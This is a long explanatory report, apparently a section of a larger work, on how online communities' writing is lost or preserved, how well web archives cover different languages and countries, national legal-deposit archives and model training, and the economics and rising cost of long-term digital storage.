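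Volunteers obtained the files of some private groups through a bug in Yahoo's export tool, which sent them to anyone who had asked to join, even if the moderators had not replied. Archive Team plans to keep this material from the public. A more complete archive could harm the members of such groups, who wrote for a closed audience and had not agreed to publish. A developer who trained on the files would be using confidential conversations.

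The best-organised users were fans of books, films and television. AO3, a fan fiction archive, reports that 200 volunteers saved about 300,000 fan groups. It acknowledges that fans could direct Archive Team's attention to their groups, which many other communities could not do. The fans then helped save cooking, genealogy and non-English groups. AO3 estimates that more than 10 million groups were lost, which is hard to reconcile with a directory of 5.6 million.

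Some of the rescued material is still hard or impossible to access. After Yahoo closed the website, volunteers collected more data through the interface its software used. By September 2022, only a third of this data was at the Internet Archive. One volunteer had another third, and nobody could find the rest. The Internet Archive also has an earlier copy, from 2015 to 2018, in a format the Wayback Machine cannot display, though a developer could still extract its text.

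When Typepad closed, LexBlog, a company that hosts legal blogs, saved 579,162 posts, according to LawNext's *As Typepad Shuts Down, LexBlog Launches Rescue Operation to Save Nearly 600,000* (2025). About 224,000 came from 51 blogs in a network run by law professors. LexBlog could not log in to more than 100 other blogs, so it copied over 320,000 posts from their public pages. Bloggers on other subjects had to move their own sites or hope that an archive had copied them. Allen's *When Typepad Shut Down, We Helped 3,684 Blogs Find a New Home* repeats WordPress.com's figure for the blogs that moved there, but it gives no total for Typepad, so it doesn't show what share of blogs were saved.

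Yahoo Answers had editions for many countries, including Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Archive Team could not finish copying the site. Quant Archive's *We archived Yahoo Answers* describes a separate archive covering 20 national or language editions. That archive holds most questions from 2020 and 2021, but its makers acknowledge that much is missing.

These cases suggest that a community's writing is more likely to survive if it was public and well linked, and if someone with technical skills cared about it. They do not provide a rescue rate for each community, and most involve American companies' platforms. In late 2025, Archive Team had projects for the Japanese question site Peing and the Chinese host Sina Cloud on hold, and much of the early Chinese web has already disappeared.

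### Why companies delete old posts

Google said it was closing Google+ because the platform was hard to maintain and 90% of user sessions lasted less than five seconds. Yahoo cited declining interest when it closed Answers, according to Good Morning America. Swarajya's *Once Popular Yahoo Groups to Stop Operations* reports that Yahoo cited privacy as its reason for closing Groups.

A platform has to pay for servers, security fixes and moderation for as long as it stays open. Its income from advertising or subscriptions depends mostly on current use, and old posts attract few readers. The company's accounts leave out the value of those posts to their authors, to historians and to AI developers who have not paid for them. Deleting the posts also removes the risk of leaking them, and Google brought forward the closure of Google+ because of a security bug.

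When Yahoo closed GeoCities, it encouraged the remaining users to keep their pages by moving to its web hosting service at $5 a month, but nobody would pay to keep a page whose author had forgotten it or died.

Outsiders have little evidence of how much each cost influences a company's decision to delete. Sophos reports that the technologist Andy Baio suspected MySpace had not wanted to pay to move and host 50 million old songs, but he had no inside knowledge. Storage costs cannot fully explain the Yahoo Groups deletion, since Yahoo kept at least some of the files for months after it blocked access to them.

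Whoever saves a platform's content takes on some of the costs the company has dropped. The Google+ files added about 4% to the Internet Archive's collection, then about 40 petabytes. The Archive took them on without any income from Google+.

### When a buyer keeps the text

A company that still has active users may find a buyer for the whole platform, including its stored text. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform at an auction that December with a bid of more than $32 million. The purchase includes the brand, apps and AI models, as well as user information so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It excludes the accounts and data of under-18s.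 A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general moved to block a sale because of the children's data. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had also set nine conditions for handling user data, but the draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

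Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. The price covers several assets, so the value of the chats cannot be worked out from it. The company has not mentioned any plan to train new models on the chats, but the buyer will control a large body of private writing that no web archive or open crawl has. Yahoo Groups users lost access to everything they had written there, much of which had been public.

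Data can also be sold separately from the business that collected it. In August 2026, Google won an auction for data from the bankrupt airline Spirit with a $10 million bid, according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for $10 million* (2026). The data is labeled "Deidentified Data" in the court filings, and it may include little or no text that customers wrote.

### Posts that disappear while the platform stays open

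Posts disappear from social media every day, even when the platform stays open. For the Pew study, Chapekis and colleagues collected nearly 5 million public tweets in real time between 8 March and 27 April 2023, taking 3,000 every half hour. They checked daily until 15 June whether each tweet was still visible, and by then 18% were gone. In 60% of these cases the account had been deleted, suspended or made private, and in the rest the user had deleted the tweet but kept the account.

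About 1% of tweets disappeared within an hour, 3% within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. A crawler that visited each tweet once, a week after it was posted, would therefore miss a tenth of them. Of all the tweets, 6% disappeared and later reappeared, for example because a private account became public again.

The losses were uneven. Nearly half of the Turkish tweets were gone by the end, and a slightly smaller share of the Arabic ones, so a collection made months later would underrepresent both languages. More than half of the tweets from accounts with the default profile picture had disappeared, and the missing tweets tended to come from newer accounts with few followers. The 60/40 split covers all languages together, so it does not show whether Turkish and Arabic speakers withdrew their tweets or lost their accounts.

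Posts about major events disappear too. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) cites Hany SalahEldeen's finding that 10% of the social media documentation of the 2011 Egyptian revolution had gone within a year. This is a lower rate than Pew's, over a longer period, but SalahEldeen looked at material about one event, while Pew sampled tweets on any subject.

Open crawls don't reach posts behind a login, so if the platform closes, only its owner and the users who saved their own copies have the text. Public posts can also become hard to archive. Anyone can read most of Reddit's forums, but the company has blocked the Internet Archive from most of its pages while selling AI developers licences to its data.

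## Which languages and countries web archives cover

The large survival studies did not sort web pages by country or language, but a few other studies have compared how well archives cover each. These studies sample web addresses from each country or language and measure the archiving rate, which is the share of addresses with at least one archived copy. The rate has varied a good deal between countries and languages.

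### Four countries in the Internet Archive

At the beginning of 2003, Thelwall and Vaughan, in *A Fair History of the Web?* (2004), compared the Internet Archive's holdings of commercial websites from the United States, Taiwan, Singapore and mainland China. They generated random addresses with names of up to four letters and each country's usual commercial ending, such as www.abc.com.sg for Singapore. They checked the sites by hand and removed any that were personal, unfinished, password-protected or in a language other than the one they were studying. For each of the 521 remaining sites, they looked up whether the Wayback Machine had saved at least one page and, if so, when it first did.

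| Country | Sites | In the archive | Average time since first capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 143 | 92% | 48 months |
| Taiwan | 141 | 72% | 34 months |
| Singapore | 94 | 70% | 28 months |
| China | 143 | 58% | 25 months |

Links explain these gaps much better than language does. The archive had almost the same share of the Taiwanese sites, which were in Chinese, as of the Singaporean sites, which were in English. Thelwall and Vaughan used two search engines to count the links from other sites to each site in the sample. The archive had 91% of the sites with at least one such link and 46% of those with none. American sites had the most links on average, and older sites have had more time to collect them. Thelwall and Vaughan concluded that the archive was biased toward well-linked sites rather than toward particular countries, but that the history of the web had given some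 countries more of those sites. They expected poorer countries to be under-represented for the same reason.

Their data support this explanation better for the United States than for the other three countries. Chinese and Taiwanese sites had similar numbers of links, but Taiwan's rate was 14 points higher. Singapore's sites had the fewest links, yet their rate was about the same as Taiwan's. When the researchers divided the time each site had been in the archive by its number of links, the difference between the United States, China and Taiwan disappeared. That test could only include sites already in the archive, so it provides little evidence about why the others were missing.

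Two decades later, archives still seem to cover popular sites better. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of the tracking code that Meta supplies to other websites, compared live sites with their copies in the Wayback Machine. The archive had a recent copy of the code's settings file for 68.3% of the installations on the most popular sites and 18.1% of those on health sites. The study attributes the gap to the way the archive relies on links to discover pages. This evidence is only indirect, because nobody would train a model on a settings file.

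### Arabic, English, Danish and Korean pages

*How Well Are Arabic Websites Archived?* (Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle, 2015), a study from Old Dominion University, searched several public web archives for 300,646 Arabic-language pages and found copies of 54%. To collect the pages, the researchers took 15,092 addresses from three web directories: DMOZ, an international directory with sections in many languages, and two mainly Arabic ones, Raddadi and Star28. They kept the live pages that at least one of four language tests identified as Arabic, then followed links from those pages to find more.

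*Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic, English, Danish, and Korean* (Alkwai, Nelson and Weigle, 2019) compares this result with samples in three other languages, which were built in the same way but started from DMOZ alone.

| Language | Pages | Archived | Archived, among pages listed in DMOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 146,526 | 73% | 93% |
| Arabic | 300,646 | 54% | 96% |
| Korean | 9,482 | 42% | about 90% |
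| Danish | 105,350 | 40% | 97% |

The Korean figure in the last column is doubtful, because the slide reports more archived pages than there were pages in the sample. For the other languages, nearly every page listed in the directory had an archived copy. The differences arise among the pages found by following links, where the rate was 72% for English and 36% for Danish.

Arabic pages listed in DMOZ were also much more likely to be archived. The archives had copies of about 59% of the 7,976 Arabic directory pages overall but 96% of those in DMOZ, which implies a rate of roughly 37% for pages that appeared only in the two Arabic directories. The archives' crawlers may have used DMOZ as a starting list, or its editors may have picked sites that were already prominent.

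Denmark and South Korea are rich, and more than 90% of people in each use the internet, so low connectivity can't account for their low archiving rates. A site's server location and address ending may matter more. Most of the Arabic pages were hosted in the United States, and fewer than 11% were hosted in Arab countries. Arabic pages with only a local server, or only a local address ending such as .sa, were less likely to have an archived copy. Most of the Danish and Korean pages used national endings and servers in their own countries. The four samples are consistent with a preference for pages on American infrastructure, but the team did not test this across languages.

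The Danish figure is also low because the researchers could not count the copies in Denmark's state web archive, which saves the country's whole national domain but is closed to the public. A low rate in this table can mean that nobody saved the pages or that the institution that saved them does not share them.

### Arabic news from 1999 to 2022

WS-DL's *Comparing the Archival Rate of Arabic and English News Stories* (2025) reports a follow-up by Hussam Hallak, of the same Old Dominion group. In September 2022 he collected the addresses of 1.5 million stories from the sitemaps of the news sites Al Jazeera Arabic, Al Jazeera English, Al Arabiya, and Arab News. Sitemaps are lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. For each year he then kept all the stories from one day on which the number of stories matched that year's median. This left 2,684 Arabic and 1,432 English stories.

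Web archives had copies of 1,435 of the Arabic stories (53%) and 834 of the English ones (58%). For stories up to 2013, the rates were 24% for Arabic and 47% for English, a much wider gap. Hallak attributes most of the increase in Arabic coverage to growth in the Internet Archive's crawling.

The post also gives 53% as the Arabic rate for 2013 to 2022 alone. If 53% is the rate for the whole sample, the recent rate must have been higher, because the earlier stories pull the average down. The recent rate varied from year to year but stayed above 40% from 2014 onwards.

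Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya are among the most prominent publishers in the Arabic-speaking world, and many other sites link to them, so a local newspaper in Sudan or Yemen is probably archived at a lower rate. Because the sample covers only one day per year, a crawler's visit in a particular week could change a whole year's figure. The archives had none of the sampled Arabic stories from 1999, 2000 or 2004. Arab News listed nothing after 2013, so all the later English stories come from Al Jazeera English. The sitemaps also presumably left out stories that the publishers had deleted, for which an archived copy would matter most.

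### Dependence on one archive

Hallak checked 18 web archives, including national collections in Japan, Australia, Iceland and Portugal and the Bibliotheca Alexandrina's archive in Egypt. Only two archives besides the Internet Archive had any of the Arabic stories. Together they had seven copies of six stories, and the Internet Archive had all six as well. Without the Internet Archive, readers would have found only six of the 1,435 Arabic stories. The Internet Archive also had far more copies of English stories that no other archive had than all the others combined, though the gap was smaller.

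Arabic pages in general had depended on the Internet Archive in a similar way a few years earlier. In the 2015 study, 97% of the archived pages were in the Internet Archive, although nine other archives had some. By contrast, WS-DL cites a 2014 study in which nine archives, without the Internet Archive, were enough to retrieve the full list of copies for 93% of the sample. Some parts of the web therefore depend more on a single archive than others do.

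Few countries outside the richer parts of the northern hemisphere have their own web archive. An encyclopaedia entry from the International Society for Knowledge Organization describes web archives as few, if they exist at all, in the Near and Middle East, Africa and South America. Smaller archives can also be hard to rely on. Price (2021), in *Research Article/Preprint*, summarises a study in which four of 17 public archives changed their base addresses over 14 months.

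In October 2024, attackers flooded the Internet Archive with traffic and stole data from it, and the archive went fully or partly offline while it secured its systems. During that time, readers had no other source for nearly all the archived Arabic stories in Hallak's sample. If the archive closed permanently, for example after losing a lawsuit, readers would lose that access for good. A publisher that blocked the archive's crawler would also leave a lasting gap in the record, since no other archive regularly copies these pages.

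AI developers may also find some of the same stories in the bulk files of Common Crawl, which was not among the 18 archives. The study does not show how many.

### The disappearance of the early Chinese web

In May 2024 He Jiayan, a Chinese blogger who writes about successful businesspeople, published an essay claiming that almost everything on the Chinese web from before the rise of the mobile internet had disappeared. According to China Media Project, which translated part of the essay, he had searched Baidu, China's leading search engine, for pages about Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, dated between 1998 and 2005. He got one result, and that page was from 2021. Searches for other entrepreneurs and pop stars gave similar results, and Google and Bing found only a handful of pages. He had posted the essay on the messaging service WeChat, which had removed it by the next day.

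Yuan (2024) repeated the test for the *New York Times* in *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'*. She found nothing from the period on Jack Ma, three entries on Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, and seven on Liu Chuanzhi, whose company Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business. For the year after the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, Baidu returned about 90 headlines, mostly from central government sites and the state broadcaster. She remembered far more coverage, much of it on the sites of newspapers and magazines that had sent reporters.

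These tests measure what search engines return, which is only loosely related to what still exists. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found that eight search platforms in China blocked all results for some political and religious queries, and for others showed results only from certain sources. An empty result for Xi Jinping, whom Yuan also searched for, is therefore weak evidence of deletion. The eight platforms included Microsoft's Bing, so the few pages He found there are weak evidence too. Filtering by date is also unreliable, as his misdated result shows. He wrote that more than 99.9999% of the content had disappeared, while Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing* quotes his "rough estimate" of more than 99%. Neither figure comes from a count. A proper measurement would start with a list of Chinese addresses from around 2000 and request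 each one, as the Pew and Old Dominion researchers did for the web in general.

Some early Chinese web pages survive abroad. The Internet Archive had at least one page from 58% of the Chinese commercial sites that Thelwall and Vaughan sampled in 2003, though it may not have saved those sites in full. The journalist Ian Johnson cited Internet Archive copies in the endnotes of his book about China's underground historians because he expected the originals to disappear.

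Yuan reports that the number of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, according to the country's internet regulator. Web Technology Surveys, a company that tracks which languages sites use, estimates that Chinese-language sites made up 4.3% of all websites in 2013 and 1.3% a decade later. However, the number of sites is a poor guide to the amount of text. A Chinese state think tank counted 41% fewer websites at the end of 2010 than a year before but 79% more web pages, 60 billion in total, according to the BBC's *China* (2011). Much writing has probably moved from separate sites to large platforms.

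He gave several reasons for the loss. Owners of personal sites gave up as the technology changed, companies closed old platforms that no longer made money, and China had no equivalent of the Internet Archive. The same things have happened elsewhere, as with GeoCities and Yahoo Groups. In the full translation of the essay in the Link mailing list's *The “Accelerating Collapse” of a country Internet*, he also named steadily tighter internet regulation and the self-censorship that came with it as key factors.

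Websites hosted in mainland China must meet registration rules that most countries do not have. Each site must file with the authorities and show a registration number, as Meta-Guide's *The Concentric Barriers of China's Internet Control* explains. The filing is free and takes up to 20 working days. Under rules issued in December 2022, internet providers must also cut off customers who have not verified their identity, according to Freedom House. An active business can easily meet these requirements, but an old personal site may go offline if its owner has lost interest or died and nobody else meets them. The number of sites that have closed for this reason is unknown.

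Censorship works partly through direct deletion. Yuan's account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, had more than three million followers and a decade of posts when it disappeared in March 2021. Censorship also changes what companies and users choose to keep. A platform that could be punished for an old post has a reason to discard its archives instead of checking them. Users hide or delete their own posts because nationalists search old writing for statements to use against the writers. The earthquake search suggests that independent journalism and personal comment on politics are more likely to be lost than official news, so a model trained on what remains would learn more of the official version of events.

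The pages that crawlers still reach are often of poor quality. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimates that adult material, gambling advertising and similar content made up about 80% of the Chinese text in a 2026 Common Crawl snapshot.

### National archives that readers must visit

Legal deposit requires publishers to give a national library a copy of what they publish. France introduced it in 1537. Several countries have extended it to the web, which in practice lets the library crawl the country's sites and keep copies without asking each owner.

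Denmark began archiving its national web in 2005. In *Big data experiments with the archived Web*, Brügger, Nielsen and Laursen describe how Netarkivet, the national web archive, crawls every site under the Danish ending .dk three or four times a year, along with other sites it considers Danish. The company that registers .dk names supplies the full list, which had 1,277,035 entries in 2015. Thelwall and Vaughan had suggested using such a list to remedy the Internet Archive's bias, because a crawler that has one can find sites without following links. Netarkivet also copies about 100 selected sites every day. To study the archive, Brügger and colleagues worked with specialists at the Royal Danish Library, who extracted crawl records and links and loaded them onto the library's computing cluster.

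The French national library (BnF) has had a legal mandate to archive the web since 2006. It has collected more than 50 billion addresses, totalling 2.3 petabytes, according to *Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025), a collection of papers from the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL). That is many times the number of pages in a single Common Crawl release, but the totals are not directly comparable because archives like this also save images and repeated captures. People may consult protected material only for research, and only inside the BnF or another authorised library.

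In the United Kingdom, six libraries have had the right to copy electronic publications since 2013. Readers can view these copies only on a computer at one of the libraries, and may not download, email or copy text, or photograph the screen, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). A cyber-attack in October 2023 took the web archive offline, and it was still unavailable in April 2026, when readers regained access to deposited books and journals. Bingham (2026) reports in *The UK Web Archive* that curators kept collecting during the outage and hoped to reopen the archive around the middle of 2026.

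These rules protect authors and publishers, who might otherwise lose sales to a free copy, and people whose personal details appear on old pages. They also keep the text from anyone who wants to train a model on it, though a developer can still get many of the same pages from Common Crawl. The pages held only by the national archive are probably those that had few links or were online only briefly, because bulk crawls are most likely to have missed them. Danish is a small language, so the missing pages could be a larger share of its usable text than they would be for English.

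### Opening library collections to model training

Exceptions in European Union copyright law allow libraries and research bodies to analyse large amounts of text for research. Others may do so if they have lawful access and the rights holders have not objected. Nasjonalbiblioteket, Norway's national library, has pointed out that these exceptions do not authorise it to pass its collections to a third party. It is therefore easier for a library to train a model itself than to give the text to a company.

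Norway has gone furthest in that direction. In 2024 the government had the library and two universities test what copyrighted text adds to a model. Adding Norwegian newspapers and books to the training text improved the models' language, according to Helsedirektoratet's *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material*. The government then asked the library to build Norwegian models and negotiate with rights holders. Nasjonalbiblioteket's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), describes an agreement with the media companies' association that compensates rights holders. Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), an agreement on using copyrighted material to train Norwegian models, lists the groups the copyright organisation signed for, including authors, journalists, translators and photographers.

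An agreement of this kind suits newspapers and books better than web archives. Most people who wrote on forums or personal sites do not belong to any of these organisations, so nobody can sign or collect payment for them. Privacy is a separate obstacle that paying authors does not remove. When Norway gave its library the right to harvest the web, the ministry proposed stricter access rules for the web archive than for other deposited material, according to a report by the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget.

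Other countries have also concentrated on digitised or cleared collections. In 2026 Sweden gave its national library extra money for the language models it trains on newspapers, audio recordings and other digitised sources, according to CENL's *Strengthening Swedish AI* (2026). The National Library of Korea plans to release out-of-copyright and copyright-cleared texts for training Korean models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Library of Korea Releases Text Data for "Homegrown AI" Training*. In Estonia, uncertainty over copyright and data law still hinders the use of Estonian text, according to Nisu and Vare's *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language* (2026).

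The BnF sees two ways to use deposited material for AI. It could confine the work to its own premises and servers, or France could create a new system for paying authors, as it has done for copies made for people with disabilities. In July 2026 the Conference of European National Librarians (CENL) began surveying its members on how they create and share text datasets and how these relate to AI models, with answers due by 15 August. The results will go into a white paper on the use of such datasets, according to CENL's *Text Datasets and AI Models* (2026).

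## What it costs to keep digital text, and who pays

A printed book can stay readable for a century untouched on a shelf, but digital files survive only while someone pays for equipment, electricity and staff. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) starts from this difference. Its lead author, David Rosenthal, spent many years working on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, and much of the analysis below builds on his work.

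### Why stored files keep costing money

Web archives keep most of their files on hard disks. The Internet Archive runs more than 28,000 of them (Rosenthal, 2026, *Internet Archive's Storage*), and at a failure rate of 2% a year it would have to replace about 560 annually. Replacing them takes little labour. Brian Wilson of the storage company Backblaze estimated that swapping a drive takes 15 minutes, so a 2% failure rate among 30,000 drives means 150 hours of work a year. Halving the failure rate would save about $5,000 in wages, on drives that cost $4 million. Wilson therefore advised buying cheap drives and designing the system to cope when they fail. The Internet Archive copes with failures by keeping copies on several machines, often in different places.

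Operators replace many drives before they fail. A newer drive holds more data in the same slot for about the same power, so at some point the old one is no longer worth the space it takes up. Rosenthal and colleagues simulated an archive whose data grew by 57% a year and found it cheapest to replace drives after less than three years.

Archives also need to check their copies, because a stored bit can change without anyone noticing. To have an even chance of keeping one petabyte (8 million billion bits) for a century with no bit altered, an archive would need each bit to have a half-life of about 800 million billion years. Rosenthal (2014) points out in *Talk at FAST BoF* that this is roughly 60 million times the age of the universe. Nobody can test a storage system against such a standard before buying it, so archives have to keep comparing their copies and repairing the damaged ones.

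Rosenthal thinks the Internet Archive is right to tolerate some loss. A page missing from its collection is far more likely never to have been collected than to have been lost. Each further cut in the risk of loss costs more than the last and leaves less money for collecting pages.

Drives make up only about a third of the cost of storage, and power, cooling, space and staff account for the rest, according to San Diego Supercomputer Center figures that Rosenthal (2012) cites in *Storage Will Be A Lot Less Free Than It Used To Be*. Rosenthal's rule of thumb, drawn from research on past projects, is that ingest (selecting, copying and processing the material) takes about half of the lifetime cost of preservation, storage a third and access a sixth. A crawler that copies millions of pages with little human attention probably spends less on ingest than a library that catalogues each item.

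Plain text takes up very little space. At an average of four bytes per token, which is typical of English, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens comes to 40 terabytes and fits on two large consumer drives. Finding a community's writing and copying it before it is lost therefore probably costs more than storing it. Web archives are much bigger because they also keep images, style files, video and repeated captures of the same page.

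### How much money would store a file forever

An archive can ask for one payment, called an endowment, when it accepts a file and invest the money to cover all future storage. The size of the endowment depends mostly on the Kryder rate (named after the engineer Mark Kryder), which is the yearly fall in the cost of storing a given amount of data.

Suppose storing a file costs C this year, the cost falls by a share k each year, and invested money earns interest at a rate r. Next year's storage will cost C(1 − k). Because money set aside now earns interest until then, the archive needs only C(1 − k)/(1 + r) today to pay for it. Call the multiplier q:

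q = (1 − k) / (1 + r)

The year after that requires Cq², then Cq³, and so on. Once the archive has paid the first year's bill, it faces the same endless series of bills with every amount multiplied by q. The total endowment S therefore satisfies

S = C + qS

and solving for S gives

S = C / (1 − q) = C(1 + r) / (r + k)

Both rates must be nominal, or both must be adjusted for inflation. The table uses r = 2%. Its last column assumes that Rosenthal's rule of thumb held when costs fell by 30% a year, and that ingest and access still cost what they did then.

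| Yearly fall in storage cost (k) | Endowment, in years of today's cost | Storage as a share of lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.2 | 33% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 42% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 57% |
| 5% | 14.6 | 70% |
| 0% | 51 | 89% |
| −2% (cost rises) | No finite sum | – |

For three decades, disks doubled in capacity about every two years at roughly the same price, so each year capacity grew by about 41% and the cost of storing a given amount of data fell by about 29%. Writers on the subject often call this a Kryder rate of 40%, referring to the growth in capacity. Under those conditions, an archive that could pay to store a file for three or four years could pay to keep it indefinitely.

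The doubling ended around 2010. Since then, the density of data on disks has grown by only about 11% a year (Rosenthal, 2026, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*). If drive prices stay level, costs fall by 10% a year and an archive needs 8.5 years' cost up front. If costs don't fall, it must cover its yearly costs from interest and needs 51 years' cost. If costs rise as fast as the invested money grows, the archive must set aside a full year's cost today for every future year, so no sum is large enough to keep the data indefinitely.

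Some institutions have offered storage on these terms. In 2010, Serge Goldstein of Princeton described a service based on his calculation that twice the initial cost would pay for storing data forever. This works if each replacement costs half as much as the one before, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. But Princeton charged $3,000 per terabyte when a shop sold disks for $50 per terabyte, which Rosenthal took as a sign that Princeton had doubts too.

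In *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model*, a blog post based on his 2012 talk, King objected that people treat endowments like a pension scheme in which new deposits pay for old ones. Unlike pensioners, who eventually die, old data has to be stored indefinitely. The usual reply, that old collections are tiny beside new ones, holds only while storage keeps getting cheaper. King concluded that archives could no longer afford to keep everything.

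### What the full simulations add

The formula treats k and r as fixed and known. Rosenthal and colleagues instead simulated storing a file for 100 years. In the model, an endowment pays to buy and run the storage media, and to replace them when their service life ends or when newer media are cheap enough to justify moving the data. Interest rates follow the 20-year record of inflation-protected US government bonds. For each endowment size, the researchers ran 100 simulations and counted how often the money lasted.

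With costs falling by 25% a year, they tried endowments of four to seven times the initial cost. The chance of lasting the century rose from zero to 100% as the endowment grew by only about 10%. Being slightly too optimistic can therefore take an archive from safe to nearly certain to fail. These multiples cannot be compared with those in the table above, because the simulation's are multiples of the initial cost of storing the file, which includes buying the media.

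The required endowment was low and almost flat at the high Kryder rates of the past, but rose steeply at low rates. Rosenthal later estimated it at about $1,000 per terabyte for three copies on disk, at 2012 prices and the historical rate of 30–40%. The endowment began to climb when the rate fell below 20%, and had doubled by 10%. At low rates, a small error in forecasting the rate also makes a large difference to the endowment, so archives have to set aside more money when they are less able to work out how much they need.

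The simulations also covered sudden price rises. In 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make disks, and prices nearly doubled. When the researchers doubled media costs for one year, the required endowment hardly changed if prices were otherwise falling fast, but rose a good deal if they were falling slowly. It rose most when the increase came in a year the archive had to replace its media. The researchers warned that they had not checked these prototypes against real archives' spending, so the general pattern of the results is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

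### Disk prices in 2025 and 2026

Archives have since had a larger price rise than the researchers modelled. Contract prices for hard disks rose about 4% in the last quarter of 2025, the sharpest increase in eight quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *HDD prices spike as AI infrastructure and China's PC push collide*. The article attributes the rise to the building of AI data centres in the United States and to government purchasing in China, which revived demand for disks in PCs. By June 2026, prices had risen for five quarters running and the increases were growing, because manufacturers were supplying data centres first, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026).

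Western Digital, one of the three remaining large hard-drive manufacturers, reported in October that its average price per terabyte had risen 28% in a year (鲍 (2026), in *西部数据电话会*, a report on its earnings call). The Kryder rate for its customers was therefore about −28%.

Small buyers have fared worse. In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) reviews eight years of his own receipts. He paid $18.00 per terabyte in November 2018 and $12.50 in November 2024, a fall of about 6% a year before inflation. In November 2026, the same shop had the same 20-terabyte drive on sale for $549.99, up from $249.99, or $27.50 per terabyte. Refurbished drives, which archives on tight budgets might otherwise buy, cost between 58% and 218% more per terabyte than he paid in 2024. This is one buyer's record, but Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, also reports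 that prices have doubled.

Making more drives could lower prices, but the two biggest manufacturers, Western Digital and Seagate, plan to meet demand by fitting more data on each drive instead. Data centres took 90% of the capacity Seagate shipped in its latest quarter, and long-term contracts already commit most of its data-centre capacity up to 2028 (鲍 (2026), in *希捷电话会*). Seagate's cost per terabyte is still falling, though more slowly than before, and its gross profit margin has passed 57% because scarcity lets it charge more. Manufacturers also widened their margins after the Thai floods, and a year later prices were still about 60% above their earlier level.

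Prices could ease if Toshiba, the third manufacturer, carries out its plan to double its output. Seagate's shares fell 10% and Western Digital's fell 7% on the news (Moadel, 2026, *Seagate Tumbles 10%, Western Digital Drops 7%*), which suggests that investors expected more competition. Seagate has also begun shipping drives that use a laser to heat the disk as they write, a technology it spent more than 25 years developing, and Rosenthal thinks this could make storage density grow faster. But Loynds (2026) warns in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* that disruption to helium supplies from the Middle East could raise prices further, because manufacturers fill large drives with helium.

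Archives have few substitutes for hard disks. The price gap reported in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* rules out solid-state drives for most archives. Tape is cheaper than disk but slow to read, so it suits spare copies better than pages that people open every day. Rosenthal summarises an industry survey by IBM researchers, who see no practical alternative to disk, tape and flash memory within ten years.

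### Renting storage instead

An archive that rents cloud storage avoids buying drives, but the cloud company can pass on its own costs. Cloudflare is raising its standard R2 rate by 23%, from $0.015 to $0.0185 per gigabyte a month, and attributes the increase to rising hardware costs (*Updates to R2 pricing in 2027*, 2026). NetApp, which sells storage systems to organisations, has raised prices on its disk-based products by up to 40% and some subscription rates by up to 35% (Kovar, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, 2026).

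Cloud storage often costs more than the advertised rate because of fees. In a survey by Wasabi, which sells cloud storage itself, about half of the organisations had exceeded their cloud storage budgets, and fees brought their spending to about double the advertised price. Some providers charge customers to take their data out. In 2012, Rosenthal and colleagues calculated that moving 135 terabytes out of Amazon's cheaper storage would have cost $10,750, slightly more than storing it there for a month. Cloudflare charges no such fee, so its customers can leave more easily.

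Rosenthal also disputes a popular comparison that makes the Internet Archive look far cheaper than the cloud. At Amazon's standard rate, storing 100 petabytes would cost about $2.1 million a month, so a year's storage would cost roughly as much as the Archive's whole annual budget. But that rate covers instant access for busy commercial services. Uploading a petabyte to Glacier, Amazon's archival service, storing it for ten years and retrieving it once would cost just under $160,000, about a sixteenth of the standard rate over the same period. This comparison makes the cloud look too cheap, because people open the Archive's pages much more often than Glacier is designed for.

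### What the price rise does to archives

The Internet Archive held 220 petabytes in January 2026 and was adding 123 terabytes a day, with at least two copies of everything. If the daily figure counts each item once, the Archive needs about 90 petabytes of new disk space a year. The drives would cost about $1.1 million at the prices Kretzschmar paid in 2024 and about $2.5 million at the November 2026 price. The difference is around 5% of the Archive's annual revenue, not counting replacements for old drives. The Archive doesn't buy drives at a shop's sale price, so these estimates are only rough.

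Hard drives are also in short supply. The 28- to 30-terabyte drives that would suit the Internet Archive best are out of stock or heavily overpriced, and it has tried to buy directly from manufacturers. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, called the shortage "a very real issue costing us time and money", according to Tom's Hardware's *Internet archival sites struggling to preserve the internet*, which draws on 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports higher costs for memory and disks and longer waits for servers. The End of Term Archive, which saves US government websites when administrations change, hopes prices will settle before it needs to upgrade.

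Some private collectors have stopped archiving until prices fall. These collectors are a small part of the system but sometimes hold the only copy of some material, as happened with data from Yahoo Groups.

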